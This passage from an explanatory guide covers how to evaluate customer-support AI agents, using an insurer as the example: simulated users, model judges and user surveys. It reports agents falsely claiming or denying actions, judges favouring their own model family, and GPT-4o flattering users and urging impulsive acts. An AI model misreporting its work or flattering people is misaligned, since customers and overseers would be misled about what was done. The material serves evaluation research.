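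These ratings come from a model playing invented people, so they show that the two measures can differ, but not how often they would differ for real customers. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users generally give the experience higher ratings than real people do.

### Better simulators

Making a simulated user sound more human does not necessarily make the test more accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, trained a system on human conversations to write instructions for simulated users, then compared the results with 483 of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected from people. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite playing the user, the error in estimating the agent's success rate with people fell from 21 percentage points to 12. With GPT-5.4 Mini it barely changed, at about 9, and with Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 21 to more than 30. A rival method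 scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour with the Gemini model but missed the human success rate by 34 points, a larger error than when the model was given no character. Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRRORBENCH*, found that scores for human-likeness can also change with the model that does the judging.

Methods for evaluating simulators have improved more clearly. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping early or favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six of the faults, and all three missed the favouritism. Their combined scores were also higher for simulated users who accepted broken work. The team's own measures detected all ten faults, but the team had also chosen those faults.

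In one of their examples, which had no planted fault, a simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files and the other only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". The researchers also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and no single one was best at all three of ranking agents, matching users' overall behaviour and staying faithful to each individual.

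### Whose requests to simulate

The mix of simulated requests should match the mix that the agent receives. Suppose the insurer's agent handles 90% of clear requests correctly and 60% of vague ones. A test of only clear requests gives a score of 90%, but if half of policyholders' requests are vague, the agent handles only 75% of them all correctly. The manager can draw the tasks from past conversations, changing personal details but keeping the customers' opening words. Reporting the score for each customer group separately can reveal poor service to older customers or those with less common dialects, which a good average could hide.

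Telling a simulator to behave like a difficult customer is unreliable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back. Its politeness became more like that of real people, but the agent's success rates moved further from those seen with real people. Changing what the simulated user knows is probably safer. A user who has no policy number can't volunteer it, and one whose instructions wrongly say that flood damage is covered will argue from that belief. Some tasks should leave out a detail the agent needs, so it has to ask. Li and colleagues found that only 24% of their agents' questions concerned something the user had left out, and that forcing one model to ask a question before acting did not improve its results.

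The agent's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 shop tasks with each of four user models, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The manager should try more than one user model and use the same ones when comparing versions of the agent.

### How often to repeat each task

An agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. τ-bench measures consistency with *pass^k*, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of *k* separate runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent passes *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. With 6 successes in 8 runs, the estimate for pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

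Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose agent A always passes half of the tasks and passes the other half 50% of the time, while agent B passes every task 75% of the time. Both succeed in 75% of runs, but pass^4 is 53% for A and 32% for B. The insurer could have staff handle the types of claim on which A often fails. This would not work for B, because it is equally likely to fail on any customer's claim.

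If the manager only wants the average, new tasks improve the estimate more than repeats do. For agent A, running 100 randomly chosen tasks four times each gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 4 for running 400 different tasks once each. A reasonable compromise is to run most tasks once and repeat those where an occasional failure would be serious.

### Signs of a misleading test

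The manager can often detect a flaw in the test by comparing its score with what happens in the live service:

| Flaw in the test | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Simulated users are clearer and more patient than policyholders | The score stays high while handovers to staff rise and conversations get longer |
| The test leaves out a group of policyholders | Handovers and complaints cluster in one region, age group or language |
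| The outcome check ignores what the agent says | Policyholders complain months later about wrong advice, though their records are correct |
| The tester trusts the agent's closing message | Claims that the agent says it passed on never reach the staff |
| Simulated users accept bad work | Their ratings rise but the outcome check shows no improvement |
| The expected outcome is wrong or out of date | The agent fails the same task in every run, and staff who read the transcript agree with the agent |
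| There are too few tasks or runs | The score of an unchanged agent moves by several points from one test to the next |
| The developer has tuned the agent to the test | Each new version scores higher, but does no better with people |

None of these signs is conclusive. Handovers also rise after a storm, when more policyholders have complicated claims.

### When to pay for human testers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Human testers are most useful when a decision depends on the score itself, for example when the agent may go live only if it succeeds in 90% of cases. They matter less for comparing two versions of the agent, provided the simulator's errors favour neither. The manager should also pay for human testers when handovers rise for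 no known reason, and recruit them from the groups that simulators represent worst.

A handful of testers won't be enough to compare simulated users with people reliably. If the true success rates were 78% with simulated users and 64% with people, the largest gap that Zhou and colleagues found, a comparison based on 30 conversations of each kind would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. With 160 of each, the margin would be about 10 points, and the manager would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so 160 conversations with people would take around 25 hours of testers' time. Even then, a tester pretending to have a flooded kitchen may explain the problem more calmly than someone whose kitchen has really flooded.

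## Scoring transcripts with a model judge

Tests show how the agent handles made-up requests. A model judge can also read all 10,000 real conversations that policyholders have with the agent each month, but these don't come with a known correct outcome. For example, nobody has worked out what the database should look like after a real refund conversation, so the judge has to decide from the evidence whether the agent handled the request properly.

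### From transcript to verdict

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes the instructions for a model judge that grades customer support agents. The judge receives:

- the agent's own instructions, including the company's policy;
- the goal of the conversation and the criteria for success;
- the tools the agent could use;
- the full conversation;
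- where available, a program's record of the tools the agent did use.

The judge then answers specific questions, such as whether the agent followed the prescribed steps in the right order and whether it claimed to have taken an action that no successful tool call supports. The judge must consider only information that the agent could see, so it shouldn't mark the agent down for missing something the customer never mentioned.

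Judges usually grade on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The principal sets an *acceptance threshold*, the lowest score at which a conversation counts as good. The threshold can combine several scores. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), a conversation passes only if the agent completed the task, transferred the customer appropriately or recognised that the request was out of scope. The agent must also score at least 4 out of 5 for following the workflow and must not have claimed an action it never took. With a rule like this, the insurer's manager can see why a conversation failed and change the threshold without running the judge again.

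The judge's instructions need a category for every kind of failure that matters, and the pass/fail decision has to depend on the resulting scores. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe their own company's food-ordering agent, whose judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. Over 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 concerned the customer's cart or the step that confirms an order, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. All 220 conversations still passed, because the pass/fail check was based only on technical failures and a few fixed rules, not on the judge's scores.

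### Faults that leave the conversation unchanged

If the insurer's agent pays the right refund but skips the required eligibility check, its reply to the policyholder is the same as if it had done the check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk to measure how a judge assesses such cases. He copied correct runs and introduced one fault into each copy. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged.

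A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching faultless runs exactly as often, because their requests and replies were identical, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from faultless ones. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of 100 faultless runs.

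The conversation can also contradict what the agent did. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents and found 287 episodes in which they broke a conduct rule. In 26.1% of these, two model judges agreed that the agent had denied doing what it had just done. Typically, it processed a credit withdrawal after the deadline, then told the customer that the withdrawal period had expired. The customer's follow-up question was scripted for a refusal, which may have prompted the denial. Still, anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

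### The GAUGE audit

Many developers choose between agents by having simulated customers talk to each candidate, scoring the transcripts with a model judge and releasing the agent with the higher score. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) audited this procedure at Amazon. They ran 14 models from six providers, most at two randomness settings, for a total of 25 agent configurations. This produced about 3,700 transcripts of shop and airline tasks from τ²-Bench. The benchmark's outcome check determined whether each task succeeded.

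The judge models had two roles. The *informed judge* acted as an operations supervisor. It received the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and scored the agent from 1 to 7, putting adherence to policy first and resolving the task second. Its instructions required a low score for a polite agent that skipped authentication. The *conversation-only judge* acted as a shopper who had just finished the chat. It rated how the conversation felt, based only on what the customer would have seen.

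A panel of three people also rated 150 transcripts, without knowing which agent had produced them or whether the task had succeeded. Like the conversation-only judge, they saw the customer's side and rated how it felt to be served. In the table, a conversation counts as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 7. The results for the two judges come from Claude Opus 4.8, the main judge model.

| | Failures among all conversations | Failures among accepted conversations | Chance that a success outscores a failure |
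|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three people | 57.3% | 57.5% | 44% |
| Conversation-only judge | 40.2% | 32.7% | 49% |
| Informed judge | 40.2% | 20.0% | 73% |

The panel was satisfied with 40 conversations, of which 23 (57.5%) had failed. Of the other 110, 63 (57.3%) had failed, so in this sample the panel's approval was unrelated to task success. These figures do not show how often agents fail in production, because the researchers selected the sample and included agents they had deliberately impaired. With only 40 approved conversations, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so approval could still be a slight sign of either success or failure.

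People who rate satisfaction without seeing the records can't be expected to detect a missing database entry. The result still matters, because developers often validate a judge by comparing its scores with human satisfaction. On these 150 transcripts, two judge models' scores correlated with the panel's ratings at about 0.85 and 0.83. A developer could have taken these correlations as proof that the judges worked, even though the panel's ratings were unrelated to success.

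The last column gives the AUC (area under the curve), which is how often a judge scores a randomly chosen successful conversation above a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. The informed judge's AUC is 73%, usually written as 0.73. The conversation-only judge does no better than chance. The conversations it accepted did fail somewhat less often than average, but that advantage reflects a single threshold and disappears over the whole scale. On the airline tasks, 325 of the 523 conversations it accepted had failed.

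The informed judge was also strict. It accepted 1,460 conversations, 292 of which had failed. Given the totals, it rejected about 80% of the failures, but also about 47% of the successes. If the insurer's judge had the same error rates and 5% of conversations failed, it would reject about 4,870 of 10,000 conversations, and only about 400 of those, or 8%, would be real failures. A threshold that is useful for choosing an agent can therefore flag far too many conversations for claims staff to read.

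Bodhwani and colleagues give examples of what each judge missed. One maths lesson included a problem in which 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The correct answer is 330 passes, but the tutoring agent said it was 165 and congratulated the student. The student gave the agent 10 out of 10 and the conversation-only judge gave it 7 out of 7, but the informed judge gave it 1. In a shop task, a customer wanted to change all their pending T-shirt orders, and the agent said it had finished when one order remained unchanged. The informed judge also gave 7 out of 7 here, even though it could see the tool calls.

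### Evidence and instructions

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence, not on the model's capability. Their experiment can't fully support this, because the two judges also had different instructions. One had to check the agent's work, while the other had to consider only how the chat felt.

Mohammadi separately varied the evidence shown to the judge and the judge's instructions, and measured how much more often it flagged runs with hidden faults than the same runs without them. When the judge saw every step and was told to check each one, the difference was 100 percentage points. When it saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, the difference was 69 points. When it saw only the reply, the difference was zero or close to it, whatever the instructions.

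Even the best version of the judge rarely checked whether the reply was true. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to otherwise correct replies. The judge caught one of them every time but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. In one case the agent said it had also cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and approved the run. These results come from one fairly small model on one simulated support desk, so a stronger judge might do better.

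Full transcripts did not help much in another study of τ²-Bench. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) asked five judge models to separate real successes from failures in which the agent had claimed success. No combination of model and instructions reached an AUC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges put too much trust in confident closing messages. This test was harder than GAUGE's, which also included failures that the agent admitted, and most of the judge models were older.

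A much simpler program did better. Advani trained it on labelled transcripts to recognise the wording typical of false claims, and its AUC was about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. When each method could flag 10% of conversations, the program found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its AUC fell below 0.7 when Advani moved it between the airline and the shop. An insurer would need to train the program on its own conversations. In Advani's tests, 50 to 100 examples of each kind were enough to adapt it to a new service.

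A judge can also use tools to check facts missing from the transcript, as *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes. The insurer's judge could look up whether a claim had reached the staff's queue. But *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tested such judges on long computer tasks, warns against assuming that more tools make a judge more accurate. A judge may confirm that the requested result exists and still overlook an action that makes the work unacceptable.

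### Ranking agents and interpreting scores

A manager can use a judge's scores to choose between agents or to decide whether one agent is good enough. Choosing requires *ranking validity*, which means the scores put the agents in the right order. Deciding whether an agent is good enough requires *construct validity*, which means the scores measure what people take them to measure.

GAUGE's informed judge ranked the agents in nearly the same order as task success did, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. The judge made many errors on single conversations, but each agent's average covered about 150 conversations, so many of the errors cancelled out. The agents also differed widely, with success rates from 28% to 87%, which made them easier to rank. The correlation was still 0.93 when the researchers used a different model to simulate the customers.

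Even the conversation-only judge ranked the better agent first in about 90% of pairs of agents whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points. Presumably the models that complete more tasks also tend to write more pleasant replies. A good ranking therefore doesn't prove that the judge can recognise a successful conversation.

Rankings were much less reliable for agents of similar quality, and developers often have to choose between versions that close. The informed judge preferred the worse agent in 27 of the 87 pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, or 31% (95% confidence interval 12% to 50%). The error rate was 45% for gaps of less than 5 points, little better than guessing, and below 1% for gaps of 10 points or more.

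Averaging the scores of all four judge models still ranked 27 pairs wrong, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close halved the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the pairs undecided. The outcome check also contributed to the errors. With about 150 conversations per agent, the difference between two measured success rates has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the agent with the lower measured rate may sometimes have been the better one.

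Some judge models made larger mistakes. GPT-5.5 ranked one version of Claude Opus 4.6 ninth, although that agent had the highest success rate (87%). GPT-5.5 also ranked one version of Qwen3-235B fourth, with a success rate of 59%.

Construct validity is harder to achieve. It would be natural to read a score of 5 or more from the informed judge as "the agent completed the task", but this was wrong for one accepted conversation in five. To see how scores respond to a known drop in quality, the researchers crippled an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing technical settings, for example by stopping it after six steps. They compared the four crippled versions with three that had only small changes:

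| | Good versions | Crippled versions |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 66% | 5% |
| Informed judge's average score (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Conversation-only judge's average score (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 4.1 |

The version that stopped after six steps never completed a task. The human panel still gave it an average score of 4.64, the second-highest of the 12 versions tested, because each message seemed helpful until the conversation broke off.

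### Bias towards the judge's own model family

Claude Opus 4.8 gave agents higher scores overall than GPT-5.5 did, so comparing the two judges' scores for Claude agents alone would not show whether Opus favoured them. Bodhwani and colleagues instead compared the gap between the judges' scores for Claude agents with the gap for all other agents. The gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents on the 7-point scale. This suggests that Opus favoured its own family, although GPT-5.5 being too harsh on Claude agents could produce the same result.

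The bias had little effect on the ranking. Opus even put the GPT-5.5 agent first, though it was third by task success. But a bonus of 0.75 points would lift an agent from 4.5 to 5.25, above an acceptance threshold of 5.

A judge may prefer answers from its own model family because they are better, not because it is biased. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families choose between pairs of answers. Qwen judges favored Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than other answers, while Yi judges seemed to have no bias. But judges from every family tended to prefer Qwen's answers, because they were better. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi judges showed the same bias toward their own family, 7.6 points. Across the four families, this bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Judges may favor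 their own family's text partly because it is familiar, since they found it easier to predict.

The order of the answers mattered more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases. An insurer that asks a judge to compare two transcripts should therefore run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

Detailed scoring instructions don't remove family bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated its own answers to health questions by nearly 11 points, though Llama models showed no strong bias. The bias was lower for criteria that are easier to verify, so "the agent checked eligibility before paying" is a safer criterion for the insurer than "the agent handled the request well".

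### A free check and a failed correction

GAUGE also tested a *completion check*, which needs no judge and records only whether the conversation ended normally. Among the 12 versions of the Sonnet agent, this check ranked quality slightly better than the informed judge did (a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.80). It did well because the crippled versions kept breaking off in the middle of a task. Among the 25 ordinary agents, 96.5% of the failed conversations ended normally, and the correlation dropped to 0.51. The insurer can run the completion check after every update to catch crashes and cut-off conversations, but a pass is only weak evidence that the agent's work is correct.

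The researchers then tried to correct the judge's scores, which depended heavily on which of six personalities the simulated customer had. Anxious and sceptical customers both got what they needed 38% of the time, yet their satisfaction differed by 1.2 points. Adjusting for personality raised the scores' correlation with task success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit the adjustment. On a personality left out of that data, the correlation fell to 0.68, lower than with no adjustment. A correction based on today's policyholders could fail in the same way when a different group starts using the agent. The manager can still use the judge's measured error rates to correct an overall estimate of failures, as long as those rates come from similar conversations.

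### A procedure for the insurer

1. **Write down what counts as a pass.** For a refund request, the agent should reach the decision that the policy requires, carry it out and describe it truthfully. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If two members of the claims staff disagree about a case, the manager should clarify the rule before asking a judge to apply it.
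2. **Let a program check the records.** In Anthropic's example of a refund, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within $100 and closed the ticket. The model judge assesses whether the agent explained the result clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up.
3. **Give the judge the evidence.** It needs the policy wording in force that day, the whole conversation, every tool call with its result, and the state of the claim afterwards. A separate question should ask it to compare each statement in the agent's replies with these records, because a judge that checks the steps may not check the reply.
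4. **Choose a judge from another model family.** If the agent runs on a Claude model, the judge should not. Where the insurer has no choice, it can have a second judge from another family score some of the same conversations.
5. **Plant faults.** The manager can take 50 sound conversations and make a copy of each with one fault, such as a missing eligibility check, a wrong amount or a false promise. If the judge flags 40 of the copies, it seems to detect 80% of faults. But if it also flags 30 of the originals, the faults account for a difference of only 20 percentage points.
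6. **Compare the judge with claims staff.** NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, says that evaluators should validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The staff should check each case against the policy and the records, not rate how well the conversation reads. Their written instructions matter too, since these can change how many errors they find.
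7. **Set the threshold to suit the use.** If staff can read 500 flagged conversations a month, the manager can choose the threshold at which the judge flags about 500, then use the labelled cases to estimate how many failures it misses.

If the judge catches about 80% of failures, measuring that rate to within 8 percentage points in Step 6 takes about 100 failed conversations. At a base failure rate of 5%, staff would have to review around 2,000 random conversations to find that many. The manager can take many of the failures from tests instead, but should include some from live conversations because the judge may miss more of those.

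How a judge scores sound conversations also matters. Mohammadi's experiment produced no false alarms in 100 faultless runs, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of conversations failed, the share of flags that were correct could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the full check when something changes, not on fixed dates. For the insurer, these changes matter most:

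| Change | Risk | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gets a new model, new instructions or new software | Its error rates change | Repeat the planted faults and the comparison with staff |
| The agent moves to the judge's model family | Scores rise although the service is no better | Add a judge from another family |
| Two candidate agents have similar scores | The insurer picks the worse one | Compare them with outcome checks on more tasks |
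| The insurer changes its policy or accepts a new type of claim | The judge applies old rules or lacks a category for new failures | Update the evidence and instructions, then label new cases |
| The developer uses the judge's score to improve the agent | The agent gets better at pleasing the judge | Have staff check conversations that the judge accepted |

A vendor could update the software that hosts the judge without telling the manager. When Mohammadi ran the same model with the same instructions on a newer version of its hosting software, the judge that saw only the reply changed its verdict on 111 of 400 runs. Having the judge score a small, fixed set of planted faults and their originals every week would give the manager a chance of noticing such a change.

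## Asking users through ratings and questionnaires

Policyholders know things that a model judge can't find in a transcript or a claims record, such as whether they understood the agent's explanation or gave up and asked a neighbour. The insurer's manager can ask for a rating at the end of the chat, such as one to five stars, or send a questionnaire later. The answers are useful only if policyholders know what the manager is asking about and those who reply resemble those who don't.

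### What a user can report

A rating combines everything the user felt about the service in one number. One star could mean that the agent gave wrong advice, that it correctly refused a refund, or that the premium has gone up. The user also gives the rating before they can know how the matter ends, such as whether a promised refund arrives.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has stricter rules about what to ask in CAHPS, a family of American questionnaires about patients' experience of care. According to *Principles Underlying CAHPS Surveys*, questions should cover matters on which the patient is the best or only source of information, and should ask only about care that the patient experienced or could observe. For example, a patient can say whether a doctor explained things clearly, but usually not whether the diagnosis was right. Each question about experience should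 also name the provider and give a time frame or an event.

By the same rule, the insurer shouldn't ask "Did the assistant give you correct information about your policy?" Jake Moffatt would have answered yes to a question like that on the day Air Canada's chatbot gave the false answer. The manager can instead ask what the assistant said and compare the reply with the policy. A short questionnaire might include these questions:

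| Question | Type | When to ask | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| You asked our chat assistant for a refund on 3 May. Has the money reached your account? | Fact | After the payment is due | Finds payments that the records show but the customer never received |
| Did the assistant tell you that your policy covers flood damage? (Yes / No / Don't remember) | Fact | Within a day or two | Shows what the customer now believes |
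| Have you contacted anyone else about the same problem since? | Fact | Two weeks later | Finds problems that the agent seemed to have solved |
| How easy was the assistant's explanation to understand? | Opinion | The same day | Only the customer can judge this |
| How satisfied were you with the way the assistant treated you? | Opinion | The same day | Shows how the service felt, not whether it was right |

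People can answer simple factual questions accurately. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) compared answers to a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown with government records. The answers matched the records for 98% of respondents on whether they had applied for unemployment benefits, and for 95% on whether they lived with children. A policyholder's memory of what a chatbot said about a clause is probably less reliable, so the manager should check surprising answers against the transcript.

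### Who answers

*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a questionnaire differ from those who don't. Suppose 7,000 of the insurer's 10,000 users are satisfied, and that satisfied users are more likely to answer:

| | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Response rate | 7% | 4% | |
| Answers received | 490 | 120 | 80% |

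The usual margin of error for 610 answers is about 3 percentage points, so the manager would conclude that between 77% and 83% of users are satisfied, when the true figure is 70%. Surveying ten times as many users would shrink the margin to 1 point but leave the estimate at 80%. The estimated odds of satisfaction are the true odds (7 to 3) multiplied by the ratio of the two response rates (7 to 4), and a larger survey changes neither.

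The manager can't see this bias in the answers, which would look the same if 80% of users were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to reply. The bias can also go the other way. If 4% of satisfied users and 7% of the rest answered, the survey would put satisfaction at 57%.

A biased survey can still show a trend if the response rates stay the same. If satisfaction fell from 70% to 60%, the survey result would fall from 80% to 72%. But suppose the fall was caused by an update that also made frustrated users close the chat before the rating question appeared, so that only 2% of them answered. The survey result would then rise from 80% to 84%.

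### A study of 8,880 customer-care sessions

A company can have a language model estimate, from transcripts, how satisfied the customers who don't answer are. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, did this for a large consumer-goods company. They work for Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of analysis. Their data covered 8,880 sessions over 30 days, which were either chats with an automated assistant or recorded phone calls with human staff. Only 537 customers, or 6%, had given a rating.

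GPT-4.1 estimated the customer's satisfaction from each transcript on a scale from 1 to 5. Its average estimate was 3.62 for sessions with a customer rating and 2.91 for the 8,343 without one. The paper's abstract gives 2.91 as the average for all sessions, but combining the two groups gives about 2.95.

Both averages are the model's estimates, so 3.62 is not the average of the ratings customers gave. It is probably close to that average, because the model's errors almost cancelled out in the chats where Hong and Potteiger could compare its estimates with customers' ratings. Using the model for both groups also makes the comparison fairer. If they had compared customers' own ratings with the model's estimates for everyone else, a model that gave lower ratings than customers did would have created a gap by itself.

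Non-response may still not explain the whole gap. Customers gave 432 of the 537 ratings inside the chat, while the sessions without ratings include phone calls, which were longer and more emotional. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between calls and chats, or from how the model scores them. Hong and Potteiger are certain of the gap's direction and doubt only its size, because they tested the model mostly on satisfied customers. A comparison within the chats alone would make the direction more convincing. Because people handled the calls, the figure of 2.91 is also weak evidence of the AI assistant's quality.

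### When the model and the customer disagreed

In the chats that customers rated, the model's estimates correlated with the customers' ratings at about 0.65. The two differed by two points or more in 83 chats, and Hong and Potteiger read all 83.

In 39 of these, the model's estimate was too high. The most common reason, in 23 chats, was that the assistant sounded polished but didn't do what the customer wanted. One customer asked where to buy a certain size of a product, and the assistant kept offering general guidance. The model's estimate was 4, and the customer gave a 1.

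The model underestimated the rating in the other 44 cases. In 29 of them, the problem was still unsolved at the end, but the customer liked how the assistant had dealt with it. One customer's delivery was missing a large bag of the product. The assistant couldn't fix this but took down the details, and the customer gave a 5, while the model had estimated a 2.

The customer's rating was the better guide to task success in the first kind of disagreement, and the model's estimate was better in the second. A manager who relied on only one of them would misread some sessions. A few ratings meant nothing. For example, one customer called the assistant "very helpful" but gave it a 1 because they had just wanted to press something.

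Leaving out all the large disagreements raised the correlation to 0.91. Removing any method's worst errors improves its score, so this doesn't show that the method is better than the full results suggest. Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that they would need to show that new instructions could help the model recognise such cases.

The model also couldn't replace asking customers whether their problem had been solved. In 86 cases with a longer questionnaire, its estimate of satisfaction with the outcome matched the customer's answer exactly only 37% of the time, though it was within one point 80% of the time. The model also estimated satisfaction with the agent and the product, and how much effort the customer had made. Most of these estimates rose and fell together, and those for overall satisfaction and satisfaction with the outcome had a correlation of 0.94, so a manager shouldn't count them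 as separate evidence that the service is good.

### The widest possible bounds

Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, a survey can only give a range. If a share *r* of users answer and their average is *m*, on a scale from *L* to *H*, the average for all users lies between

*rm* + (1 − *r*)*L* and *rm* + (1 − *r*)*H*.

The lower figure is the average if everyone who didn't respond would have given the worst score, and the upper figure is the average if they would all have given the best. In the customer-care study, *r* is about 0.06 and *m* about 3.62, so the true average could be anywhere from 1.16 to 4.92. Strictly, *m* should be the average of the customers' own ratings, but so few responded that changing it by half a point would move each bound by only 0.03.

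For the insurer's survey, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 5% to 99%. The gap between these bounds equals the share of users who didn't answer, so the manager would need replies from 80% of users to narrow it to 20 percentage points. Major household surveys can reach that response rate, but smaller ones usually fall well short. Dutz and colleagues reviewed recent economics papers and found an average response rate of about 81% for data from large US household surveys, but only 50% for surveys the researchers had run themselves. About 47% of the people invited to the Norwegian survey completed it. Based on their answers alone, the share of adults employed before the lockdown could be anywhere from 30% to 83%. The records showed it was 57%.

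These bounds are too wide for most decisions, but they show how much of any narrower estimate comes from assumptions about people who didn't respond. Reminders, follow-up calls and weighting can all narrow the range, and each relies on a different assumption.

### Reminders and rewards

A reminder reduces bias only if it raises the response rate proportionally more among the people who were less likely to answer the first invitation. If it doubled the response rate of both satisfied and dissatisfied users, the insurer would have 1,220 answers instead of 610 but would still estimate that 80% were satisfied. If it raised the rate to 14% among satisfied users and 10% among dissatisfied users, the estimate would fall to 77%, which is still too high.

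Rewards for answering can raise the response rate while making the bias worse. Statistics Norway randomly gave the people it invited different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The response rate was 45.7% among those offered nothing and 51.6% among those offered the best chances. But respondents in the first group had earned 18% more before the lockdown than the population as a whole, while those in the second had earned 30% more. Reminders had the opposite effect, bringing in people with lower earnings and less work. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some people who hadn't responded had seen the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others had never seen it.

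Offering rewards at random can, however, reveal bias without outside records. Because chance decides who gets the offer, the groups should give the same answers on average unless willingness to respond is related to what people would say. In Norway, 10.4% of respondents offered the largest rewards said they had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 7.5% of those offered nothing.

The insurer could offer half of its users entry in a prize draw and compare the two groups' satisfaction. This assumes that the offer doesn't change how people answer, which is less certain for opinions than for facts because a prize may improve people's mood. With 300 answers in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 6 points, so a small bias could go unnoticed.

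### Following up a random sample

The manager can also try hard to reach a random sample of the people who didn't answer, which can be more informative than sending thousands of extra invitations. In the insurer's example, 9,390 users didn't answer, of whom 6,510, or 69%, were satisfied. If staff phoned 200 of the 9,390 at random and all 200 answered, about 139 would say they were satisfied. Applying that share to all 9,390 and adding the 490 satisfied users who answered the survey gives an estimate that 70% of all users are satisfied, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

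The method assumes that nearly everyone in the sample answers. If 60% of the satisfied users picked up the phone but only 40% of the others did, the estimate would be 77%, and most of the bias would return. The manager should therefore report how many people staff failed to reach. If 160 of the 200 answered, the widest possible bounds would be about 19 points apart instead of 94, before allowing for chance. The method also assumes that people give the same answers by phone as online, though some may give kinder answers to a caller.

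J-PAL, a research centre that runs experiments on poverty, used to advise that raising the response rate in part of a sample and giving those answers more weight would reduce bias. After the findings of Dutz and colleagues, it changed its guidance to say that a high response rate doesn't necessarily mean a small bias.

### Weighting the answers

*Weighting* makes answers from under-represented groups count more. It assumes that within each group, people who answer are like those who don't. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) describes this as the assumption behind many standard corrections.

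Suppose the agent finished 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations alone, and 80% of those users were satisfied. It handed the other 4,000 to staff, and 55% of those users were satisfied. If 8% of the first group and 4% of the second answered the survey, and satisfaction didn't affect who answered within each group, 74% of respondents would be satisfied. Weighting the groups by their true sizes would correct this to the true rate of 70%.

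But if satisfaction itself affects who answers, with response rates of 7% and 4% as before, weighting would lower the result only from 80.3% to 79.8%, because satisfied users are over-represented within both groups.

Weighting survey answers can increase the error. Among Norwegians offered the largest rewards, the survey overestimated the share of people who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points. After Dutz and colleagues weighted the answers by age, sex, schooling and immigration status, the overestimate rose to 4.6 points. People who answered only because of the reward were similar to other respondents in these characteristics but very different in work and earnings.

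An insurer has better information for weighting survey responses than age and sex. It knows who asked for a refund, who was refused one and who came back with the same question. A useful first check is to compare respondents with everyone else on these facts. If the agent refused a refund to 30% of users but to only 15% of those who answered, the survey has missed many of the people most likely to be unhappy. Even if the two groups look the same, they may still differ in ways the records don't show.

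### The GPT-4o update

Even if every user answered, the ratings could mislead a company that had trained its agent to get good ones. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

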